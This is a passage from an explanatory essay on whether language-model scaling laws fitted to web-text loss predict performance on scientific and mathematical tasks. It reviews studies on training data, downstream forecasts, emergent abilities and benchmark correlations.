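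Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot. Model size, context length (how much text a model can take in at once) and the settings of the training algorithm made almost no difference, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, generally had a minor effect. Even replacing Llama, a transformer like nearly all well-known language models, with Mamba, which processes text by a very different mechanism, had little effect.

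They compared two Llama models with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on C4, a web dataset, and the other on the uncopyrighted part of The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal texts. Their losses on FineWeb-Edu were almost the same, at 3.29 and 3.32, but on The Pile the C4 model had a loss of 4.05 and the other 2.75. Replacing Llama with a Mamba model of about the same size changed none of these figures by more than 0.08.

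Two models with the same loss on web pages can have very different losses on other kinds of text, because a model best predicts the kind of text it trained on. Web loss alone is therefore not enough to estimate a model's loss on scientific papers, but someone who also knows the training data can make a fair estimate without knowing much about the model's design. Commercial models are harder to forecast because companies often keep their training data secret.

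Web text doesn't really follow a single scaling law either. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 versions of a web dataset by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They trained over 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters on them and measured loss on many kinds of text, including arXiv papers and biomedical articles. Cleaning the web text changed both the exponents and the other constants of the fitted law. Stricter cleaning did not always help, and one exponent rose after some filters and fell after others.

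The best filter also varied with the test text. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked the 14 filtered datasets by each constant of the scaling law, the rankings for different test texts agreed only moderately, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.46. A developer who filters web data to get the steepest curve on general text may therefore not get the steepest curve on papers.

### Do academic subjects improve at the same rate?

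An average loss can also hide differences among the sciences, or between the sciences and other subjects. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, propose a formula for whether such gaps close as computation F increases:

G(F) = E_treatment(F) / E_baseline(F) = γ × F^Δβ

Here E is the total error, not the irreducible loss. G is the error on the subject of interest divided by the error on a baseline subject. The constant γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the rate for the subject of interest. If Δβ is negative, the subject of interest improves faster and catches up with a baseline that is ahead. If Δβ is positive, it falls further behind, and if Δβ is zero, the ratio stays the same.

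Held and colleagues trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP each, 85 on each of three large datasets. They measured loss on the answers to MMLU questions, with science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the baseline. Loss on humanities, social science and miscellaneous questions started higher than on STEM questions, then fell to the same level or close to it. On the Nemotron-CC dataset, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM questions and from 3.16 to a fitted 1.61 on humanities questions. The ratio G fell from about 1.29 to 1.03, which gives a Δβ of about −0.05.

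Held and colleagues rightly present this as good news about gaps between subjects. But if the other subjects caught up with STEM, then STEM was improving more slowly than they were. A law fitted to the average of all subjects would therefore have slightly overestimated STEM's improvement over this range.

I would not extend the trend far, a reader might say, and the formula itself gives a reason.

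The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so nothing in it keeps the ratio from passing 1. With the Nemotron figures, humanities would overtake STEM at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the gap would keep growing indefinitely. Improvement on STEM may have slowed simply because the loss on its answers was already closer to the irreducible level. The test also compares exam answers across academic subjects, not web pages with papers.

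In another part of the study, Held and colleagues measured loss on written English from different countries. As computation increased, the gap in loss between Canadian and American English slowly narrowed, but the gaps between American English and both Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened. Loss improved faster on varieties with more English-speaking internet users. A scientific specialty with few pages online could plausibly fall behind in the same way, though these experiments didn't test that.

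### Changing the training text

If training data matters this much, developers might get better results by training directly on scientific text. Three well-known projects tried this, though they mostly report test scores instead of loss.

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) went furthest in training on scientific text. They trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on 106 billion tokens, 83 percent from papers and only 1 percent from general web pages. Because this was little text for such large models, they went through it about four and a quarter times. Loss on held-out text kept falling for every kind of source until the start of the fifth pass, when the largest model began to overfit. Repetition can thus extend the supply of papers about fourfold, which helps little because the worked example of the Direct Approach needs some 60,000 times more text than all papers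 contain.

Galactica was good at recalling science, writing 68 percent of equations correctly from their names, against 49 percent for a version of GPT-3. On MATH, a set of competition-style school problems, it scored 20.4 percent, against 8.8 percent for PaLM, a general model from Google with 540 billion parameters. Its lead over Chinchilla was less clear. With a little over half of Chinchilla's training computation, Galactica scored 35.8 percent on the mathematical subjects in MMLU, against Chinchilla's 35.7 percent. Its score rose to 41.3 percent when Taylor and colleagues prompted it to write out its working.

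But training on papers does not fully explain Galactica's results, because Taylor and colleagues also put exam-style questions and worked solutions into the pretraining text, including the training problems from GSM8k, a set of school word problems. Galactica also did better than two larger general models, OPT and BLOOM, on a collection of mostly non-scientific tasks. Learning from scientific text therefore carried over to other subjects to some extent, which suggests that scientific and general text have a good deal in common.

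Minerva allows a cleaner comparison because its developers kept the general model they started from as a control. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued training PaLM, at three sizes, on a dataset of 47.5 percent mathematical web pages, 47.5 percent arXiv papers and 5 percent general text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after this training. OCWCourses is a set of 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems from MIT courses.

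| Parameters | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8k | MMLU, STEM subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 → 14.1 | 1.5 → 7.7 | 4.1 → 16.2 | 22.0 → 35.6 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 → 27.6 | 5.9 → 12.9 | 33.0 → 52.4 | 39.1 → 53.9 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 → 33.6 | 7.1 → 17.6 | 56.5 → 58.8 | 58.7 → 63.9 |

On MATH, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which had more than 60 times as many parameters. It was also slightly ahead on the MIT problems, but far behind on GSM8k and the STEM subjects of MMLU. Extra training on technical text therefore made up for a large difference in size on problems full of formal notation, but not on word problems or questions that need broad knowledge. Making PaLM larger improved results on all four tests, though slowly on MATH. The largest model gained least from the extra training on GSM8k and MMLU, but it also received far less of it (26 billion tokens, against 164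 billion for the smallest), so this doesn't necessarily mean that technical text helps larger models less.

Minerva's results do not show whether the improvement came from the papers or the web pages. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *DeepSeekMath* by training copies of a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on different mathematical datasets, for 150 billion tokens each.

| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU, STEM subjects |
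|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| MathPile (over 85% arXiv papers) | 2.7% | 3.3% | 15.7% |
| arXiv papers only | 3.3% | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) | 11.5% | 8.9% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus (mathematical web pages) | 23.8% | 13.6% | 33.1% |

Training on web pages improved mathematical problem-solving much more than training on papers, which had almost no effect. Repetition does not explain the difference, because OpenWebMath is less than half the size of the set of arXiv papers, so the model saw it more times. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters and previous training on code, got slightly worse on MATH after training on papers. Its success rate on a set of formal proofs fell from 21.7 percent to 16.4 percent after training on MathPile and to 11.9 percent after training on arXiv papers alone.

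Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would give 25 percent, so a score of 9 percent means the model often failed to give a usable answer. It may have become worse at answering questions without losing knowledge of physics. Shao and colleagues also warn that they had not tested arXiv papers mixed with other data, or larger models. They still made arXiv papers 10 percent of the training mix for their final 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 36.2 percent on MATH, higher than the largest Minerva model.

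In another experiment, they trained the small model on 400 billion more tokens of general text. Its score on GSM8K did not change, and its score on MATH rose from 3.0 to 3.2 percent. With 150 billion tokens of mathematical text instead, the scores reached 20.5 and 13.1 percent. For a model this small, more general text did not substitute for mathematical text, although PaLM's gains with size suggest that general text helps more when the model grows too.

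Science, or at least mathematics, does seem to need specialized training text. But worked solutions written for students appear to help a model more than research papers do, so "scientific text" may be the wrong name for what is needed. Taylor and colleagues suggest this may be because people do many steps in their heads and write down only the main ones. This is especially true of papers, whose readers can fill in the rest.

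### Better prediction without better reasoning

The papers experiment also shows that a low loss on papers does not guarantee better problem solving. Training on 150 billion tokens of papers did not make the model better at solving problems, though it almost certainly made it better at predicting papers, if only because it learned their notation and stock phrases. Shao and colleagues do not report how well their models predicted papers.

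A model's loss on the answers themselves can also fall without its accuracy improving. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, followed the predicted curve as closely as its loss on other tests did, but its accuracy on ARC-Challenge never rose above chance.

These experiments also did not reproduce the situation that the Direct Approach requires, in which the supply of papers stays fixed while the rest of the training text grows by many orders of magnitude. Brandfonbrener and colleagues changed the whole dataset, and Lewkowycz and colleagues added technical text at the end of training. Neither design can measure how much the hundredth trillion tokens of ordinary web text would improve a model already trained on every paper.

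## Training experiments: does lower loss bring better scientific answers?

Before training a large model, a developer knows how much computation it will use but not how it will score on a science exam. Developers usually estimate the score in two steps, using one curve to predict loss from computation and another to predict the score from loss. Researchers call a formula that predicts test scores a downstream scaling law.

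### A forecast for a school science test

Meta used this method to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would do on ARC-Challenge, the school science test (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Its researchers first trained smaller models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, and measured their loss on the correct answers to the ARC questions. This loss followed a straight line when plotted against computation on a logarithmic scale, and the researchers extended the line to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the budget for the largest model.

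For the second step, they fitted an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from loss. They added models from the older Llama 2 family, which had used more computation than the small ones. The combined forecast was only slightly too low, although the large model used 3,800 times more computation than any model used to fit the straight line.

This is good evidence that lower loss on scientific answers brings more correct answers. It is weaker evidence for the transfer assumption, because Meta's researchers measured loss on the science questions themselves, rather than on web text, and fitted a new line to that loss.

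The ARC score was also relatively easy to predict, because near the top of an S-shaped curve even a sizable error in the loss hardly changes the predicted score. After further training, the finished model answered 96.9 percent of the ARC questions correctly. The second step also required much less extrapolation than the first, since the largest Llama 2 model had used only about 50 times less computation than the new one. The same finished model scored 51.1 percent on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, and predicting that score would require a separate curve.

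### Why scores can jump while loss falls smoothly

The Llama method works only if small models already get some questions right, and on harder tests they often get none. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It concluded that extrapolating from smaller models' scores could not predict such abilities.

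Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, gave a simple explanation for many of these jumps. Suppose a model gets one step of an answer right with probability p. Its loss on that step is ln(1/p), so p = e^(−loss). If the answer needs k correct steps, and mistakes are independent of each other, then:

accuracy = p^k = e^(−k × loss)

In the table, the loss per step halves from each row to the next.

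| Loss per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 14% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 88% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 94% | 78% | 29% |

On a test of 100 twenty-step problems, the first two models would solve about zero and two, and the next two would solve 14 and 37. The loss does not change suddenly between these models, even though the rise in scores looks like a sudden new ability. If loss per step fell at the same rate as the reducible loss in the original Hoffmann fit, each row would take about 90 times the computation of the one above it. Over the four rows, computation would then grow by a factor of more than 700,000 while scores on hundred-step problems stayed near zero.

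Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, the sudden rise became smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies, though the researchers acknowledged that mistakes are not really independent.

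Partial credit is a good way to study progress, but it doesn't make a model useful any earlier. For many scientific problems, the all-or-nothing score is what matters, because a derivation with one wrong step out of twenty is usually still wrong.

A later benchmark of multi-step questions in Korean shows the same pattern with much larger models. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) compares 19 models, whose scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and then rose sharply. A regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' performance on every step except the last, which in one group of questions was a simple division. The most likely explanation is that errors accumulated over the earlier steps.

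The formula also gives the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p). For a model that gets 99 percent of steps right, that length is 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it is 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

But their own experiment shows that the formula is too simple. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns, partly because seeing their earlier mistakes in the text led models to make more. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns,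 but Sinha and colleagues found that increasing size did not stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones, while reasoning training did. A forecast that assumes a constant p will therefore overestimate how well a model with only pretraining does on long problems.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to forecast scores on tests where small models score zero. The researchers made the tests easier by a controlled amount, for example by showing the model the first 30 percent of a worked solution. Small models then scored above zero, and giving more help had much the same effect as using a larger model. This let them fit one S-shaped surface to scores across model sizes and amounts of help, and use it to predict scores without help.

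Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints to predict a large model's score from smaller models, in a family trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, stayed at the noise level until about 10^22 FLOP. With hints from a stronger model that was given the solution, they predicted the largest model's score of 25.9 percent to within 3 points, using only models of up to 10^20 FLOP. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, including the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, two simpler kinds of hint cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

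So progress on a hard science test may still be predictable even when a model scores zero. But the hints come from a worked solution, so the method cannot forecast success on a question that nobody has answered.

### How often the forecasts work

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is the most skeptical study of downstream scaling laws. Without training new models, it reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier project to check whether scores followed a nearly straight line when plotted against a standard transformation of the loss. They did on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

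The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, to compare models trained on C4, the web dataset, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. The RedPajama models did better at the same loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code, even though the models and their answers were the same.

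It is hard to predict scientific performance from loss on web text because two equally reasonable choices of reference text can give opposite answers about which model will do better. There is no rule for deciding which choice is right for chemistry.

Later in 2025, researchers at Apple reached a much more optimistic result. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. They left loss out and predicted accuracy directly from computation:

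−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is training computation, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why this works, but the p-to-the-k calculation gives a formula of the same form. In that calculation, −ln(accuracy) equals k times the loss per step, so if the loss per step falls as a power law, −ln(accuracy) does too.

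Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points. It was 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.5 on SciQ, another set of science exam questions, but 5.6 on GSM8K, the largest error of the twelve. In a separate comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct formula and more than 4 for the two-step method. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the first step growing in the second.

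The two results are compatible because the studies used different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept one recipe and one data mix, fitted only scores at least 5 points above chance, and did not extrapolate very far. Lourie, Hu and Cho included tasks on which small models show no signal, and counted a flat line followed by a steep rise as a failure. An S-shaped formula may fit some of those cases.

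A more recent paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate two questions that the dispute treats as one: whether models with the same loss have similar abilities, and whether a model's next score can be predicted from its loss. The paper relies on the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities whenever they have the same loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues checked this with two transformer designs, at sizes from 4 million to 134 million parameters. On the easier half of the ARC questions, all the models fell on a single curve relating loss to accuracy. For a fixed body of text, lower loss puts any model further along the same curve, but that curve might be straight, bent or flat for a long time, so the next score can't necessarily be predicted from it.

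Changing the training text breaks this relationship, as *Small-Scale Experiments* acknowledges. In Apple's experiments, Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone, with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Accuracy improved along the expected curve on eight tests, but the models stayed at chance on mathematics and code. Their main mix, which was 10 percent mathematical reasoning and 15 percent code, had given usable curves on both.

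This is the most direct evidence in these studies against applying a web-text scaling law to reasoning. The C4 models followed a scaling law, but over that range it did not predict their performance in mathematics. A much larger C4 model might still have begun to solve problems, which would be consistent with the table of steps.

Meta found that specialized training data helps larger models less. When its researchers added the training problems from GSM8K and MATH to the last part of pretraining, an 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. A quarter of the larger model's training text was already mathematics and reasoning, so this result doesn't show that ordinary web text is enough at that scale.

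Developers often change their training text. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta changed the data mix and the tokenizer and went from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion. Even so, its researchers could fit one curve relating loss to ARC accuracy across both model families. They measured loss on the correct answers rather than on general text, which probably made the relationship far less sensitive to the change in training text.

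Averaging loss over general text also discards information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested S-shaped laws that predict accuracy on 66 tasks from average loss. It used each model's true future loss, so errors could come only from converting loss to accuracy. The average error was still 3.56 points, compared with 1.99 points for a small neural network given the probability of every token, along with the model's scores from the first fifth of training.

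Most of that gain may have come from the early scores. On ARC-Challenge, the S-shaped law missed by 3.2 points and the full network by 1.4, but a network given only past scores, with no loss data, missed by 1.6. On MMLU, the large multiple-choice exam, the errors were 3.6, 2.0 and 2.1, in the same order. For these tests, a model's early scores predicted performance better than its average loss did. Hu and colleagues also found that the S-shaped laws' errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on a repeat run of a familiar one.

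### Facts and reasoning want different models

Even when the training text is fixed, a single loss figure can hide a difference that matters for science. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best split of a compute budget between parameters and training tokens is the same for every skill. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and measured loss on the answers in 19 datasets, some testing factual knowledge and the others code.

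At a given compute budget, a larger model trained on less text did best on factual questions, while a smaller model trained on more text did best on code. One possible reason is the training mix, which was 58 percent factual documents and only 20 percent code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11 to over 80 percent and the share of factual text from 22 to 85 percent, at the smallest compute budget. Raising the share of text on a skill increased the best model size for that skill. But when code and factual text had equal shares, the best model for factual questions was still larger. They suggest this is because facts are harder to compress. A programming rule covers many cases, but knowing one compound's boiling point is little help in predicting another's, so a model has to store each separately.

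This qualifies the claim that equal loss means equal ability. If a large model trained briefly and a small model trained for longer reach the same average loss, they should still differ somewhat in what they know and how well they write code.

The practical effect is probably modest for large models. The choice of validation text moved the best parameter count by more than 30 percent at the smallest budget, but by only a little over 10 percent at the three largest. Training a model of the wrong size also raises the loss only slightly. With the original Hoffmann constants, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters and twice its tokens would have a total loss within 0.01 of Chinchilla's.

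The finding matters for science because many exam questions need both recall and multi-step reasoning. Naming the enzyme that a drug blocks requires a stored fact, while working out a dose from reaction rates requires a chain of steps. No single exponent from web text can therefore describe science as a whole. The rate of improvement on a chemistry test would depend on how much of the test is recall, so a test with more calculation could improve at a different rate in the same training run.

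It is unclear how far code can stand in for scientific reasoning. Roberts and colleagues chose code because reasoning is hard to define, which is reasonable. But code has a strict grammar and is very repetitive, and they measured how well models predicted the reference program, not whether the models' own programs ran. Their result supports a difference between facts and code, but extending it to judging whether an odd reading comes from a faulty instrument would be a guess.

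### Models trained on scientific data

Two studies from 2026 trained models on scientific data from the start, instead of on web text. They show whether lower loss brings better scientific results in such models. The models do not read English, so the studies cannot show how a chatbot will do in a chemistry exam.

In particle physics, a scaling formula fitted to small models accurately predicted the loss of larger ones. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) used about a billion jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions, to train models to sort jets into 210 classes. They fitted the Hoffmann formula to models trained with at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained five larger ones, the biggest with 113 times more computation. The formula predicted the loss of all five to within 1 percent. An error of 1 percent would be large compared with the 3.5 percent drop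 in loss from the smallest of the five to the largest, but the average error was only 0.26 percent.

They then gave the models two standard tasks that were not part of the first stage of training: recognizing jets from top quarks, and distinguishing jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons. Across 141 models, those with lower loss in the first stage tended to be better at rejecting the wrong jets on both tasks. The largest model roughly matched a specialized one that had physics built into its design, though the specialized model was about 5 percent better at rejecting the wrong jets in the top-quark task, and its lead grew on a stricter version of that measure.

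The formula carried over from text to physics with different constants, α ≈ 0.23 and β ≈ 0.06, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 in the original fit for language. With the physics constants, halving the reducible loss would take about 3 million times more computation, instead of about 90 times more. The physics figure is very rough because the experiments could not determine the irreducible loss, and Uslu and colleagues warn that the tokens and training tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Still, a forecaster who assumed the language exponents would have underestimated the computation needed by orders of magnitude. Uslu and colleagues also limit their claim to these tasks, and do not say that loss would predict performance on "arbitrary new physics questions".

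The results in chemistry were less encouraging. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings. The models had up to 204 million parameters and were trained on 0.7 billion to 42.4 billion tokens. Loss fell steadily as model size, data and computation increased. It also fell on the molecules used in the later tests, so better prediction carried over to new molecules.

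Lower loss often did not bring better answers. Sagawa and Kojima tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV or what its quantum properties are. Larger models tended to do better. With model size fixed at about 5 million parameters, increasing the training data from 0.7 billion to 2.7 billion tokens usually helped, but adding more brought little gain or made results worse. Longer training helped least. Results peaked before the model had gone through its data once, even though loss kept falling for four passes. When Sagawa and Kojima left the trained model unchanged and added only a simple output layer, lower loss during training went with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks.

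These models were tiny by current standards, and the fixed one may have been too small to use more data. But loss and task performance can also diverge in language models. In machine translation, loss can keep falling while standard measures of translation quality get worse, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

The most likely reason for the difference between physics and chemistry is how similar each training task was to the tests. The physics models were trained and tested on the same task, classifying jets. The chemistry models learned which strings of symbols make a plausible molecule, but a molecule can be plausible whether or not it stops a virus. With scientific text, the similarity depends on the question. Predicting the next token is nearly the same task as answering the question when a paper states the answer, such as a melting point,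 but the two tasks are very different when only a new experiment can provide the answer.

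## Comparisons across published models: do general and scientific scores rise together?

Training experiments are the best way to find causes, but they are expensive, so most of them use small models. Comparing models that developers have already released is cheaper because it requires no training. If models with better general scores also have better scientific scores, regardless of who made them, the link is at least not limited to one experiment. But released models differ in size, age, training data and purpose all at once.

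### Compression and test scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 31 public base models compress text. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because the standard method gives short codes to tokens the model gives a high probability. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Bits per character is therefore the loss in different units, much like the bits per byte in the comparison of Chinchilla and Jurassic-1.

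Huang and colleagues used text from June to October 2023 so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They paired each kind of text with tests of a related ability.

| Text | Tests |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | Five tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge |
| Computer code from GitHub, mainly Python | Three programming tests |
| Mathematics papers from arXiv | GSM8K, MATH, SAT mathematics questions and the mathematical part of MMLU |

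In each of the three areas, the correlation between bits per character and the average score was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a falling straight line. Across all 12 tests, the correlation was −0.93, and the fitted line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 points.

The transfer assumption held less well when the text did not match the test. Huang and colleagues found that mathematics scores correlated much more weakly with compression of web pages than with compression of mathematics papers, so loss on web text is the poorer guide to mathematical ability. Even a small mismatch had some effect. MMLU scores had a correlation of −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks.

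Low loss on mathematics papers may be a sign of mathematical ability without being its cause. Experiments by Shao and colleagues contradict the idea that learning to predict such papers makes a model good at mathematics. Published models that compress papers well are usually large and extensively trained, and they have probably also been trained on many worked solutions, which could explain their ability.

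The correlation also depends on which models are included. Huang and colleagues left out models too weak to get meaningful scores, so their line cannot show when an ability will first appear. They also excluded three Qwen models from the mathematics results because the models seemed to have been trained on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, and even on some MATH test problems. All three generally scored above the line. Excluding them is reasonable, but it means the line holds only for models that were not trained specifically for the benchmarks.

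Huang and colleagues' evaluation included almost no experimental science. Its only science questions came from ARC-Challenge and MMLU, which they counted as tests of knowledge and common sense, and they did not measure loss on chemistry or biology papers.

For code, a later study by Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found a curve instead of a straight line. They tried the earlier method on newer code models and at first saw no clear relationship, partly because of how the models formatted their answers. On one programming test, the scoring program could extract no code from 136 of the answers produced by StarCoder2-3B, a small model. Xuyang and colleagues trained every model on about 5,000 extra examples to fix this, and they used a wider range of programming tasks and languages. They then found a correlation of −0.956 between bits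 per character and the logarithm of the score.

Each equal drop in bits per character adds the same number of points to the score on a straight line, but multiplies the score by the same factor on a logarithmic curve. If one drop raises a score from 20 to 30 percent, the next raises it to 40 percent on the line but to 45 percent on the curve. The earlier formula for answers with many steps has the same shape as the curve. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the straight line was only the tail of such a curve. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of models, but they give different forecasts for better models.

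### One general component

Other researchers ignore loss and look only at how scores on different tests are related, usually with principal component analysis. This starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while having no correlation with the first, and so on. If models that do well on one test do well on all of them, the first component captures nearly all the variation, and a single number summarizes each model's scores well.

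Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight tests, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and a programming test. The first component, a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97 percent. The second component emphasized mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

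They then used these components in place of computation in a scaling law. For a model in family f, trained with computation C, the law has two steps:

S = θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

score = σ(β × S + α)

S is the model's position on the components, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently a family, such as the Llama 2 models, turns computation into ability. α and β depend on the test and are the same for every family. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation. Ruan and colleagues could skip the first step and calculate S from a model's test scores, so the law works even for models whose training computation is secret.

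Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, then predicted how 30 stronger models would do on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Their predictions were much more accurate than ones based on training compute alone. In May 2024, they published predictions for models that did not yet exist, and these held up for models including the largest Llama 3.1. They also used weaker models to make good predictions of GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model must act over many rounds.

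This is good evidence that ordinary test scores predict performance on quite different tasks, but only indirect evidence about science. The only scientific material in the eight tests was ARC-Challenge and some MMLU subjects, and none of it was at research level.

Newer tests include harder science. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes tests created since 2023 and finds that the first component explains about half of the variance. All its weights are positive, so scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the expert-level science questions, tend to rise and fall with the others. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight, 0.30, followed by a programming test at 0.29 and a mathematics competition at 0.28, but these differences are too small to set it apart. Unlike the base models in the earlier study, many of these models had reasoning training, so pretraining alone cannot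 explain the general component.

The 97 percent figure is for three components and the figure of half is for one, so the fair comparison is between 80 percent and half. Even that gap has several possible explanations.

The share of variance that the first principal component explains depends partly on the number of tests. If n tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component explains (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n of the variance. With r = 0.7, this is 85 percent for two tests and about 72 percent for twenty. If the tests are unrelated, each component still explains 1/n of the variance, so three components would explain 38 percent of the variance in eight unrelated tests.

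The size of the first component also depends on the choice of tests and models. Ruan and colleagues used text-only tests, while Epoch AI included tests of vision and computer use, which depend on more varied skills. A sample that runs from very weak to very strong models has a larger first component than a sample of models with similar ability. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which can make tests look more closely related than they are.

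Epoch AI also compared how pairs of tests rank the models. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so science was not a separate category. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. One of its tests covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order.

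### When two abilities share only a date

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose developers release four models a year and test each one on language and on planning experiments. One team works on language and another on planning, and neither team's work helps the other. Each team raises the score on its own test by 20 points a year. The table gives each model's language score, then its planning score.

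| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15, 15 | 15, 25 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 |
| 2023 | 35, 35 | 35, 45 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 |
| 2024 | 55, 55 | 55, 65 | 65, 55 | 65, 65 |
| 2025 | 75, 75 | 75, 85 | 85, 75 | 85, 85 |

Among models released in the same year, language and planning scores are unrelated. Yet across all 16 models their correlation is 0.95, and the first principal component explains 98 percent of the variance. The language score also predicts the planning score well, with a typical error of 7 points, because it indicates roughly when the model came out. If the planning team stopped work in 2026, the language score would immediately stop being a good predictor.

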